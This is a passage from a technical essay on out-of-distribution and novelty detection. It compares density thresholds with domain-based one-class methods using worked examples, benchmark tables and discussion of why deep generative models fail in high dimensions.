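Results on the difficult comparisons improved substantially with network size, while results on the easy one got slightly worse. Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and examines the shape of the distribution around each input. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average difference in AUROC between the detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small network to 0.005 with the large one. They conclude that the quality of the features matters more than the choice of score. In their examples, the features of familiar images spread out in larger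 networks rather than clustering more tightly, but the features of unfamiliar images moved even further.

The pattern was similar in text. On CLINC150, a test that includes requests outside a known list of intents, the label-free Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.791 with the older language model BERT and 0.903 with Qwen3-4B.

This is a good answer to the experiment with dogs, but a network pretrained on a huge collection of pictures has probably seen many of the objects in the test sets, so those objects are unfamiliar only in the sense that its classifier has no label for them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a large improvement in detection on ImageNet-OOD for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD's images. This improvement is useful if the system will mostly encounter ordinary unlabeled objects, such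 as plums. It gives less reason to expect success on objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

### Training a network to predict distance

Another reply is to change what the network learns. In *Distance Learner*, Chetan and Kwatra (2022) train it to output the distance from an input to each class instead of a probability. They assume that each class lies on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The classifier picks the class with the smallest predicted distance and rejects the input if that distance exceeds a tolerance. It is domain-based because each class's domain is the set of points within the tolerance of its manifold.

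Training requires points at known distances. For each training example, Chetan and Kwatra use its nearest neighbours to estimate the flat surface that touches the manifold at that point. They create a new point by moving a little way from the example along this surface, then a chosen distance δ at right angles to it. The new point gets a target distance of δ for its own class and a fixed high value for every other class. The original examples get a distance of zero from their own class.

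Chetan and Kwatra tested the method on artificial spheres and spirals in up to 500 dimensions. An ordinary classifier assigned almost 100% confidence to points very far from either class, while the distance network rejected them. The distance network also withstood small deliberate changes to the inputs about as well as a network trained to resist them.

The training points all lie on the manifolds or in narrow bands around them, so the correct behaviour further out was observed in these networks but is not guaranteed. The method also needs a good estimate of each manifold. For the spirals in the robustness test, the estimate was too poor, so Chetan and Kwatra used the exact formula instead. They did not test the method on photographs, which have no such formula.

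### Results on near and far inputs

OpenOOD is a benchmark that gives researchers common datasets and measures. It divides unfamiliar datasets into near and far by their similarity to the familiar data, as Genç et al. (2026) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. For ImageNet, however, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the division is based on how hard the datasets are to detect, so near inputs are harder by definition.

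The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The results for Swin-T, a fairly small image network, come from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) and include that paper's own new score. The last column comes from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), which reports the best of 21 scores for each set on EVA02-L, a larger and more accurate network.

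| Unfamiliar set | Group | Swin-T, softmax | Swin-T, nearest neighbours | Swin-T, Vendi score | EVA02-L, best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | near | 80.9 | 87.4 | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| NINCO | near | 61.2 | 59.3 | 41.9 | 16.9 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 37.3 | 31.9 | 15.2 | 1.2 |
| Textures | far | 60.9 | 39.7 | 42.9 | 21.2 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 49.3 | 39.6 | 25.7 | 5.8 |

The best combination accepts about 1% of unfamiliar plant images but a third of the images in SSB-Hard, where the softmax score on the smaller network accepts four fifths. Textures counts as far but is harder than NINCO for EVA02-L, so the groups overlap in difficulty. A score that works well on one network can also fail on another. ASH, which modifies the features before computing an energy score, accepted more than 93% of the images in every set on Swin-T.

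The results for EVA02-L are probably better than an engineer could expect in practice. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best score for each set after seeing the results, while a deployed system has to use one score for all inputs. EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of the classes in SSB-Hard, so those classes may not have been new to it.

The unfamiliar images in most benchmarks also come from different collections than the familiar ones, so a detector may respond to a difference in style instead of a new class. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid this by taking unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Some of its photographs are mislabelled because they show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled as an electric ray. Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept the 655 for which they agreed on a class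 outside the list.

EVA02-L accepted 65.0% of these images with its best-performing score. A frozen DINOv3 network with 6.7 billion parameters, plus a linear classifier trained on its features, did only slightly better, accepting 64.4%. Large-scale pretraining doesn't solve the hardest near cases, at least with these scores. The test is deliberately severe, because every image had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, and more than half show close relatives of the class they were mistaken for.

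Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried networks that match images with text. These can compare an image with the 1,000 familiar class names and a list of other names, and reject it if the other names fit better. When the list held names that a language model had suggested as close relatives of each class, the best network accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images. It accepted 6% when the list held the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The features could separate most of these images from the familiar classes, but only with the correct names, which nobody has before the images arrive.

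## Whether a domain is more than a region of high density

Thresholding a density and fitting a domain both produce a region of accepted inputs. A defender of densities can therefore object that a domain is only a density level set, and perhaps a poor estimate of one. Several theorems support this objection, but they all assume that the training examples are a random sample of the inputs the classifier will later receive. Duin and Pekalska reject that assumption.

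### The smallest region that holds most of a class

A minimum-volume set is the smallest region that contains at least a chosen share of a class, such as 95%. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (2016) describes accepting inputs inside this region and rejecting all others as the most powerful test at a given rate of false alarms, which is true if novelties are uniformly distributed. We saw earlier that no region with the same share of the class has a smaller volume than a level set, so if the region can have any shape, the minimum-volume set is a level set.

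Boundary methods also fit a small region to the data, but they allow fewer shapes. This restriction makes no difference for a class that follows N(0,1), because every level set is an interval. If a class has two clusters, however, a single ball has to cover the empty space between them, which a level set can leave out. A kernel removes most of the restriction on shape, so we might expect a kernel method to approach the level set as the sample grows.

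The more direct route is to estimate the density and threshold the estimate. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) calls this a plug-in estimate and reports that researchers most often use the Parzen method for it. According to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, this route is relatively demanding but can also rank the inputs on each side of the boundary. The objector holds that boundary methods estimate the same region and differ only in taking somewhat less work.

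### Finding a level set with an ordinary classifier

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that a two-class classifier can find a level set without estimating a density. A reference distribution μ describes where novelties are likely to appear. The relative density h(x) is the density of familiar inputs at x divided by the density of μ there. An input x counts as anomalous if h(x) is at most ρ, a threshold the designer chooses. If μ is uniform, this is the usual threshold on the density of familiar inputs.

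The designer then draws artificial inputs from μ and trains a classifier to tell them from the real ones. If a share s of the combined data is real, Bayes' rule gives

P(real|x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

This is above 1/2 exactly when h(x) exceeds (1 − s)/s. Setting s = 1/(1 + ρ) makes that bound equal to ρ, so the best possible classifier has its boundary at the edge of the level set.

In the earlier example of two normal classes, outliers spread evenly from −50 to 50 have a density of 0.01. A threshold of 0.001 on the mixture density therefore corresponds to ρ = 0.1, which means the designer should mix ten real inputs with each artificial one. An input at x = 7.25, where the mixture density is about 0.001, is then equally likely to be real or artificial. Engineers already added artificial outliers as a rule of thumb. Steinwart and colleagues justify the practice, but warn that other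 ways of sampling the outliers may work badly.

The same idea makes it possible to score any accepted region, however someone produced it:

(false rejection rate + ρ × volume) / (1 + ρ)

Here "volume" means the share of μ inside the region. We can estimate the first term from held-out examples and the second from artificial ones. By this score, a domain can at best tie with a level set. In the example, the level set from −3.25 to 7.25 scores 0.0101, while the two domains with a cutoff of three standard deviations, which together cover −3 to 7, score 0.0103. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of regions approaches the level set if and only if its score approaches the lowest possible value. They also prove that the score of an SVM trained on real and artificial inputs approaches this value with enough data, under mild conditions on the kernel and its settings.

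Steinwart and colleagues compared the new SVM with the one-class SVM, a single Gaussian and a Gaussian mixture. On artificial ten-dimensional data that were roughly Gaussian, the Gaussian models did best, and the new SVM came next at most thresholds. The one-class SVM was clearly worse when the accepted region was large. On 11,664 hourly summaries of one computer's network traffic, collected over 16 months, the new SVM and the Gaussian mixture were nearly tied, and both were much better than the one-class SVM at almost every threshold. Steinwart and colleagues acknowledge that the score may be unfair to the one-class SVM, which doesn't use a reference distribution.

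*Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) still bases a neural detector on this link between level sets and classification. But the theory does not predict results well for some image problems. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that estimating a level set directly should work better than training a classifier against uniform noise, since both find the same region in the end. In its experiments, this intuition did not extend to deep networks when the anomalies were natural images. Natural images are far from uniformly distributed among all possible images, so a uniform μ is a poor model of such anomalies.

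### What a one-class SVM converges to

The most direct support for the objection concerns a boundary method. Vert and Vert (2006), in *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms*, study a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel that gets narrower as the number of examples grows. The method looks for a function f that minimises

the average of max(0, 1 − f(xᵢ)) + λ‖f‖².

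The first term pushes f up to 1 at the examples, and the second keeps f small elsewhere. As the kernel narrows, ‖f‖² approaches the ordinary integral of f². With unlimited data, the problem then splits into a separate one at each point x, which is to choose the value a that minimises

p(x) max(0, 1 − a) + λa².

Here p(x) is the class density. For a below 1, the derivative is −p(x) + 2λa, so the best value of a is p(x)/(2λ). If that is more than 1, the best value is 1. The SVM therefore converges to the density divided by 2λ and capped at 1, if the kernel narrows slowly enough.

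Suppose a class follows N(0,1) and λ is 0.1. The limiting function is 1 between −1.17 and 1.17, then falls to 0.27 at 2 and 0.02 at 3. It does not reflect differences in density in the centre of the class, but towards the edges it is a rescaled density. *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (2015) also notes that the function approximates the tail of the density and can be very inaccurate elsewhere. The tail is enough to define a region of high density, because any threshold below 1 gives a level set of the density.

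Convergence to the limit can be very slow. Even under the most favourable smoothness assumption that Vert and Vert consider, halving their bound on the error in ten dimensions would require more than 100,000 times as many examples. The theorem also holds λ fixed, and in the limit λ determines how many examples lie outside the boundary. The theorem therefore applies to the method with slack, in which duplicate examples already affect the boundary.

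The formula also suggests what happens without slack. As λ gets smaller, the limiting function gets closer to 1 wherever the density is above zero, a region called the support of the distribution. *Learning Sets with Separating Kernels* (2012) treats estimating the support and estimating a level set as related but separate problems. If the support is convex, a natural estimate is the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them, and duplicating examples doesn't change it. For a bounded class, the support is very close to what Duin and Pekalska mean by a domain. For a normal distribution, the support is the whole space, so a domain method needs another way to decide where the class ends.

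### A uniform density inside the boundary

Hendrickx and colleagues list one-class classifiers and density models as separate ways to build a novelty test. But a domain can also be read as a density model whose density is uniform inside the boundary and zero outside. This description is exact for the strict enclosing ball. A uniform density on a region of volume V is 1/V at every example, so the likelihood of N examples is 1/V^N, which is highest for the smallest ball that contains them all. Copying an example increases N but doesn't change which ball is best.

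Any bounded region is a level set of some density, namely the uniform density on that region. Calling a domain a level set is therefore informative only if the density is the one that produced the examples.

The uniform model can also disagree with the domain-based rule when classes overlap. In the earlier example, the first class's ball had radius 2, the second's had radius 3, and both contained the input (3.7,0). Uniform densities on these balls are 1/(4π) and 1/(9π), so with equal priors the first class has a posterior of 9/13, or 0.69. Duin and Pekalska's rule assigns the input to the second class, because it lies deeper in that class's ball. They don't treat the size of a domain as evidence about how often the class produces a particular input.

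The objector has a better argument about the union of balls. If we replace the Gaussian bumps of a Parzen estimate with flat ones of radius h, the estimated density is above zero exactly on the union of balls. The union is therefore a level set of an ordinary density estimate, at the lowest possible threshold. Only at that threshold does the region not depend on how often each example occurs. A hundred copies of one example raise the relative density around it, but they don't change where the density is zero. The two sides can agree that the region is a level set and still disagree about whether to discard the examples in the least dense areas.

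### Readings from a machine at two loads

Suppose an engineer records 100 sensor readings from a healthy machine. The machine ran mostly at low load that week, so 95 readings are spread evenly between 18 and 22. The other five, taken at high load, are 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62.

The engineer first fits a Parzen estimate with a bandwidth of 1 and discards the 5% of readings with the lowest density. The density is between 0.12 and 0.22 at the low-load readings and at most 0.01 at the high-load ones, so the five discarded readings are those at high load, and the rule rejects every reading near 60. The union of balls, by contrast, uses the largest nearest-neighbour distance, 1, as its radius, so the domain consists of the intervals from 17 to 23 and from 57 to 63.

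If the machine keeps running as it did that week, the density rule does what the engineer asked. With a threshold halfway between 0.01 and 0.12, it accepts readings from about 17.4 to 22.6. If faults produce readings spread evenly between 0 and 100, the rule misses about 5% of them, while the union of balls misses 12%. The density rule catches more faults because it rejects the rare healthy readings.

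Now suppose the factory gets busier and half of the later readings are at high load. The density rule, which was set to reject 5% of healthy readings, rejects at least half of them. The union of balls still accepts every healthy reading that stays within the recorded ranges. The theorems in this section still hold, but they assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the later readings, which is no longer true. A level set of the old density and the domain of the machine's healthy readings are then different regions.

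A defender of densities has several ways to repair the rule:

- Discard nothing. With a threshold just below the lowest density among the readings, the rule accepts the intervals from about 16.1 to 23.9 and from 58 to 62. This is practically a domain.
- Set a separate threshold for each load, as Hechtlinger and colleagues did for each class. The engineer must have recorded the load and know that it matters.
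- Give the high-load readings more weight. This requires knowing how often the machine will run at high load.

Domains are most useful to an engineer who can't predict the mix of loads but is confident of having recorded their full range.

### One faulty reading

Suppose a loose cable adds a reading of 90 to the original 100 readings. Its nearest neighbour is 62, so the radius of the balls rises from 1 to 28. The domain becomes a single interval from −10 to 118 and accepts every reading between 0 and 100, including all the faults.

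The density rule discards the bad reading, 90, because it has the lowest density. But 5% of 101 readings is five, so the rule also discards 58, 59, 61 and 62 and still rejects most readings at high load. Discarding only 1% would give the ideal result, removing 90 and keeping both loads, but to choose that figure the engineer would have to know that about one reading in a hundred was bad.

If the engineer had recorded only one genuine reading at high load, say 60, it would be 38 away from its nearest neighbour and look even more suspicious than the fault does here. Duin and Pekalska take an isolated example as a sign that the sample doesn't cover the domain well. This suggests a practical test: run the machine again under the same conditions. More readings near 60 would confirm the high load, while a loose cable is unlikely to produce 90 again once somebody has fixed it.

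### Tax's comparisons

Tax compared three families of one-class methods. The density methods included a Gaussian, a Gaussian mixture and a Parzen estimate. The boundary methods were SVDD, k-centres and a nearest-neighbour method. K-centres covers the class with a few balls of equal size, while the nearest-neighbour method gives each example its own radius. The reconstruction methods describe a class by a set of prototypes or a lower-dimensional surface and reject inputs far from it. One of these, the self-organising map, arranges its prototypes in a grid so that neighbours on the grid stay close in feature space.

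Most of the tests used artificial classes in two, five or ten dimensions, with between 10 and 100 training examples. The tests used 1,000 outliers, usually drawn uniformly from a box around the class. The error was the false acceptance rate, integrated over thresholds that accept between 50% and 95% of the class. It ranges from 0, for perfect separation, to 0.45. For a Gaussian class in two dimensions, the lowest achievable error was about 0.105.

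When the training and test examples came from the same distribution, the Parzen estimate always gave acceptable results and was often the best. SVDD failed with ten examples, even in two dimensions. If four of the ten become support vectors, the expected rate of false rejection is about 40%. With larger samples, SVDD's results approached those of the Parzen estimate.

Tax also used handwritten digits from the maps of a Dutch public utility. The digit 0 was the familiar class and the other nine digits were the outliers, so this test doesn't rely on uniformly distributed outliers. The table gives the error multiplied by 100 for four ways of describing each image. Zernike moments and Fourier descriptors are numerical summaries that don't change when the image is rotated.

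| Features | Gaussian | Parzen | SVDD | Nearest neighbour | k-centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zernike moments | 2.80 | 0.45 | 4.63 | 11.67 | 0.25 |
| Fourier descriptors | 4.00 | 0.04 | 16.22 | 1.60 | 1.02 |
| Profiles | 0.65 | 0.08 | 9.58 | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Pixels | 21.60 | 0.09 | 17.22 | 2.36 | 0.86 |

The Parzen estimate was the best method on three of the four descriptions. The Gaussian did worse than SVDD on pixels, so modelling a density doesn't help if the assumed shape is badly wrong. Tax attributes the poor results of SVDD on pixels and Fourier descriptors to a lack of examples. But when Steinwart and colleagues tried a Parzen method on their own data, they found it substantially worse than the other methods in every case.

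The test most relevant to Duin and Pekalska's argument used training examples with the wrong frequencies. Each feature followed a triangular distribution between 0 and 1 in training and a uniform one in testing, so the class covered the same region in both. By our calculation, a density rule that used the exact training density and rejected the least dense 5% of the training distribution would wrongly reject 31% of the test examples in two dimensions and 52% in five.

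For large samples, SVDD and the self-organising map did best. The Parzen estimate did worse than both, and worse than some simple prototype-based methods. But with 25 examples in two dimensions or 100 in five, a rough description of the class was enough, and the Parzen estimate still worked well. The clearest case for a boundary method is therefore 100 examples in two dimensions. The wrong frequencies should matter more in five dimensions, but the samples were apparently too small to show this.

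In the chapter's conclusions, Tax states that density methods perform very poorly when the training distribution is wrong. This is stronger than his description of the experiment, where he says they worked well but not best. He also cites vibration data from a water pump as a case where SVDD handles atypical training data well. In the chapter's pump tests, however, the Parzen estimate was among the best methods on two sets of features. SVDD did better than the Parzen estimate on a third set, but the difference was not very significant, and every method had trouble separating normal operation from faults.

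Another test added five unlabelled outliers to a Gaussian class. The nearest-neighbour method performed much worse, as the example of the loose cable suggests. The Parzen estimate hardly changed, and SVDD was also unaffected because its slack let it leave the outliers outside the boundary. SVDD, the boundary method with the best results on wrong frequencies, can therefore discard examples, but doing so makes it depend on frequencies again. This compromise may have worked well because the triangular distribution thins out gradually and has no small, separate group like the high-load readings.

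### Ellipsoids with and without frequencies

In *Domain Based LDA and QDA*, Juszczak, Tax and colleagues make a more controlled comparison of density-based and domain-based classifiers. Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis normally estimate a covariance matrix for the classes by maximum likelihood. The domain versions instead describe each class by a minimum-volume ellipsoid that may leave out a fraction ν of the examples. Both approaches use the same family of shapes, so any difference in results comes from how they fit the shape. The tests covered small samples and cases where the training and test examples came from different distributions.

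The machine readings show why the choice of ν matters. In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval. The 100 original readings have a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 8.8, so a Gaussian set to accept 95% of its distribution accepts readings from 4.8 to 39.2 and rejects the high load. The smallest interval that contains every reading runs from 18 to 62, so it accepts both loads and everything between them. With ν = 5%, the smallest interval runs from 18 to 22 and again rejects the high load.

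### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would change the frequencies while keeping the extent of the class fixed, and would use real faults instead of uniform outliers. An engineer could collect a large pool of healthy readings at known loads and draw training sets from it in which high-load readings make up 5%, 50% or 95%. Some sets would also contain 1% or 5% faulty readings. The rules tested should include a density rule with one threshold, a density rule with a threshold for each load, a union of balls, and SVDD with and without slack. The engineer would first adjust the rules to reject the same share of healthy readings when the mix of loads is the same in training and use, then test them on the other mixes. If a domain is only a level set, the domain and density rules should get worse together. If Duin and Pekalska are right, the rate of false rejection should stay about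 the same for the domain rules but rise for the density rule with one threshold.

That would still not show how often real changes affect only the frequencies. Finding out would require training on machines at one site and counting how many healthy readings from other sites fall outside the range seen at the first. The domain approach relies on class extents being stable, so it needs that number to be small. If many readings fall outside, a domain fitted at one site will also reject healthy machines elsewhere, and the engineer will need examples from more sites whichever method they choose.

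## Densities and domains in high dimensions

Most of the examples so far had one or two features, but a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. With that many features, both densities and domains behave in ways you wouldn't expect from small examples. The problem first became widely known for densities.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of images of animals and vehicles. They computed the model's density for images outside the training set in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure therefore means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density at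 a typical house number was roughly 2^3300 times higher than at a typical new CIFAR-10 image. A rule that rejects low densities, as Bishop proposed in 1994, would accept the house numbers more readily than the new CIFAR-10 images.

The same thing happened with a flow trained on pictures of clothing, where new clothing images averaged 2.96 bits and handwritten digits averaged 1.83. Two other kinds of model also gave the unfamiliar images higher densities: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Averaging five flows didn't help. The failure was one-sided, since a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities.

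Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to variance. The two collections have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house numbers have 11% to 21% less variance, depending on the colour channel. The house-number images therefore lie closer to the middle of the CIFAR-10 distribution, where the density is higher. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density of any image, and images of a single flat colour had the highest densities.

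A small difference in variance has a large effect only when there are many features. Suppose each feature of a familiar class independently follows N(0,1), and the outliers' features have the same mean but a variance of 0.8. Scoring inputs by the class's exact density, which rules out estimation error, gives an AUROC of 0.46 with one feature, slightly worse than guessing. With 1,024 features the AUROC is about 0.0002, so nearly every outlier has a higher density than nearly every member of the class.

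### The empty centre of a Gaussian

The squared distance of a sample from the centre of this class is the sum of 1,024 squared features, each of which averages 1. The sum is therefore close to 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45, and almost every sample lies about 32 from the centre. The log density falls by half the squared distance, so it is about 512 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher at the centre than at a typical sample. The density itself is about 10^222 times higher there, even though samples practically never fall near the centre.

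Samples rarely fall near the centre, where the density is highest, because that region has so little volume. A ball of radius 16 around the centre has about 10^-308 of the volume of a ball of radius 32, so even with its higher density, the chance that a sample falls inside it is below 10^-141. The region where samples do fall, here a thin shell, is called the typical set in information theory.

A density threshold that accepts 95% of the class accepts everything within 33.2 of the centre, including the centre itself. A domain-based method does no better, because the smallest ball around a large sample has nearly the same centre and a slightly larger radius. By Duin and Pekalska's measure of depth, the empty centre is the most secure member of the class. The outliers with a variance of 0.8 lie about 28.6 from the centre, so both rules accept practically all of them.

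This is consistent with the earlier result that a level set is the best region when outliers are uniformly distributed. A ball of radius 30 has less than 10^-44 of the volume of a ball of radius 33.2, so uniform outliers would almost never fall into the hollow, and cutting it out of the region would gain nothing. But real outliers, such as house numbers, may be concentrated there.

### Typicality tests

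If familiar inputs lie in a shell, a test can reject densities that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, start from the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over the class. They reject a batch of M inputs when

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε.

For the Gaussian and a single input, the left side is half the difference between 1,024 and the squared distance from the centre, so it equals 512 at the centre. With ε set to accept 99% of the class, the test accepts inputs whose distance from the centre is between 30.1 and 33.8. It rejects about 99% of the outliers with a variance of 0.8.

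A neural model has no such formula for H, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. They choose ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, but only 1% of familiar batches. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters, because the letters and the clothing had nearly identical densities. The test is also of limited use to a classifier that must decide about one image at a time, since all the images in a batch must come from the same source.

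In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) test single inputs using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. They divide the squared gradient of the log density by the log density's curvature. For the standard Gaussian, this ratio equals the squared distance from the centre divided by the number of features, so it is 0 at the centre and close to 1 on the shell. The usual ratio varies on real data, so they fit a one-dimensional kernel density estimate to the ratios of familiar inputs and reject inputs whose ratio is rare. They report accuracy close to that of the best diffusion-based detectors with about a tenth of the computation.

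Genuine samples have typical properties other than their distance from the centre. An input whose 1,024 features all equal 1 lies exactly 32 from the centre, so it passes both tests. But its features average 1, while the average for a genuine sample is almost always within 0.1 of zero. The centre itself has an ordinary average, but genuine samples almost never lie near it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses this conflict between distance and average to argue that any notion of typicality depends on which property one checks.

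### Geometry, architecture or error

According to the typicality explanation, the house numbers have a high density but occupy so little volume that the model would hardly ever produce them. Nalisnick and colleagues support this by noting that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a more general version of the typicality test worked well on the earlier benchmarks, and concluded that the failures of density thresholds aren't unequivocal evidence that the model is badly calibrated.

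Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the failure to what flows learn. They found that flows capture correlations between neighbouring pixels and learn general-purpose transformations that aren't specific to the training images. A picture with smooth, predictable surfaces can then get a high density whatever it shows. Detection improved when they changed the flow's coupling layers, which transform part of an image using the rest of it, to favour the picture's content. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) similarly reports that the problem is less severe in flows built from dense networks instead of convolutions and coupling layers. These experiments are good evidence against a purely geometric explanation, because the architecture changed while the kinds of images stayed the same.

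Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to error in the estimated density. They assume that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap. Under this assumption, the true density of CIFAR-10 images is zero at every image of a house number, so a model that gives those images a high density is wrong.

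Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object that adding any amount of Gaussian noise to the images makes both densities positive everywhere. That is true, but a positive density can still be very low. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and every house-number image differs from every possible CIFAR-10 image by at least ten levels in each of its 3,072 values. The noise density at the house numbers is then at least e^153,600 times smaller than its peak. If the two kinds of image are that far apart, a classifier using the correct density would still reject the house numbers.

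An error of this kind can also be almost undetectable during training. For example, a model of the 1,024-feature Gaussian might spread one millionth of its probability over a compact group of outliers whose features have a variance of 0.25. Its average loss on familiar data would rise by a millionth of a nat, and only one sample in a million would look like an outlier. But its log-density at those outliers would be about 700 nats higher than at familiar inputs. So a good test likelihood and a long run of realistic samples don't show that the density is right where there was no training data. The absence of house numbers among Glow's samples is consistent with both the geometric explanation and an error of this kind.

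### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument applies to perfect densities and to any number of features. A density depends on how someone chose to record the input. If an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), the density becomes

p(z) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f stretches volume around x. Where f spreads points apart, the density falls.

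Suppose a factory makes wooden cubes with sides between 1 and 3 cm, and the density of the side length L is L/4. The largest cubes have a density of 0.75 and the smallest 0.25. If the factory records volumes instead, each density is divided by 3L², which gives 0.028 for the largest cubes and 0.083 for the smallest. The order has reversed, so a rule that rejects low-density inputs would start with the largest cubes instead of the smallest.

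Le Lan and Dinh prove three more general results, under mild conditions:

- Some change of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then separate any inputs.
- By changing just one coordinate, it is possible to give the inputs any chosen densities, as long as these stay above some positive minimum.
- With two or more features, it is possible to swap the densities of any two inputs without altering the overall distribution. The proof rotates a small region so that the two points trade places.

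The third result matters for methods that map images to a standard Gaussian, because it shows that the overall distribution doesn't determine which inputs end up in the dense part.

An image's coordinates are its pixel values, which depend on decisions about sensors, brightness curves and file formats that had nothing to do with novelty. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, white pixels are about a thousand times rarer than near-black ones, but the near-black pixels spread over a thousand times the volume. The two kinds therefore have equal densities, and a perfect density model doesn't flag the white pixels, which a person would pick out.

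The ratio p(x)/q(x), where q is the density of unfamiliar inputs, stays the same under a change of coordinates because both densities are rescaled by the same factor. Using a threshold on p alone amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs are uniformly distributed in the data's original coordinates.

The true domain of a class also contains the same objects whether we record side or volume. The factory's cubes have sides from 1 to 3, or equivalently volumes from 1 to 27. This is an advantage of domains over densities, but a fitted domain largely loses it. Suppose the training examples have sides of 1, 2 and 3. The union of balls takes the largest nearest-neighbour distance, 1, as its radius and accepts sides up to 4. The same examples have volumes of 1, 8 and 27, so the largest nearest-neighbour distance is 19 and the rule accepts volumes up to 46, or sides up to 3.58. A cube with a side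 of 3.8 is therefore accepted if we record its side but rejected if we record its volume.

The interval from the smallest to the largest example avoids this because it depends only on the order of the values. With several features, a box built from each feature's range also avoids it when features are changed individually, but not when a change mixes them. Enclosing balls depend on distance and minimum-volume regions of unrestricted shape depend on volume, and f can stretch both by different amounts in different places.

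### When a better fit detects worse

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), outliers follow N(2,1), and the model is N(μ,1). The best fit, μ = 0, gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the model an absurd description of the data but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then ranks inputs from left to right. Choosing such a μ requires knowing that the outliers are on the right. If they followed N(−2,1) instead, the absurd model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855.

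The paper reports the same conflict in real features, using a Gaussian mixture with one component for each ImageNet class. Gradually replacing the measured covariance with the identity matrix worsened the mixture's fit to familiar images but steadily improved its detection of similar unfamiliar classes. With flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images first improved and then declined as the fit got better. A diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, did reasonably well on plants and animals when its training loss was used to score images, but it failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them, so a low loss was poor evidence that an image was familiar.

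Some of the conflict arises when a model includes differences that don't matter to the user. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. A model that distinguishes breeds makes each dog look 100 times rarer than each cat, although neither is novel. A domain isn't affected by these frequencies, but neither is a density model with a separate threshold for each breed.

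In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about densities. They suspected that densities fail because they are computed on pixels, so they fitted a diffusion model to the features of a trained classifier and used it to compute a density for each input. The table shows the AUROC on near and far unfamiliar images.

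| Familiar images | Group | Diffusion density | Single Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On the two CIFAR collections, the more flexible density model detected unfamiliar inputs far better than the simple one, the reverse of the pattern in the Gaussian mixtures. On ImageNet-200, the flexible model performed close to chance on the near images. Järve and colleagues suspect that it was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes. They may be right, but the nearest-neighbour score was better in every row and does not require fitting a density.

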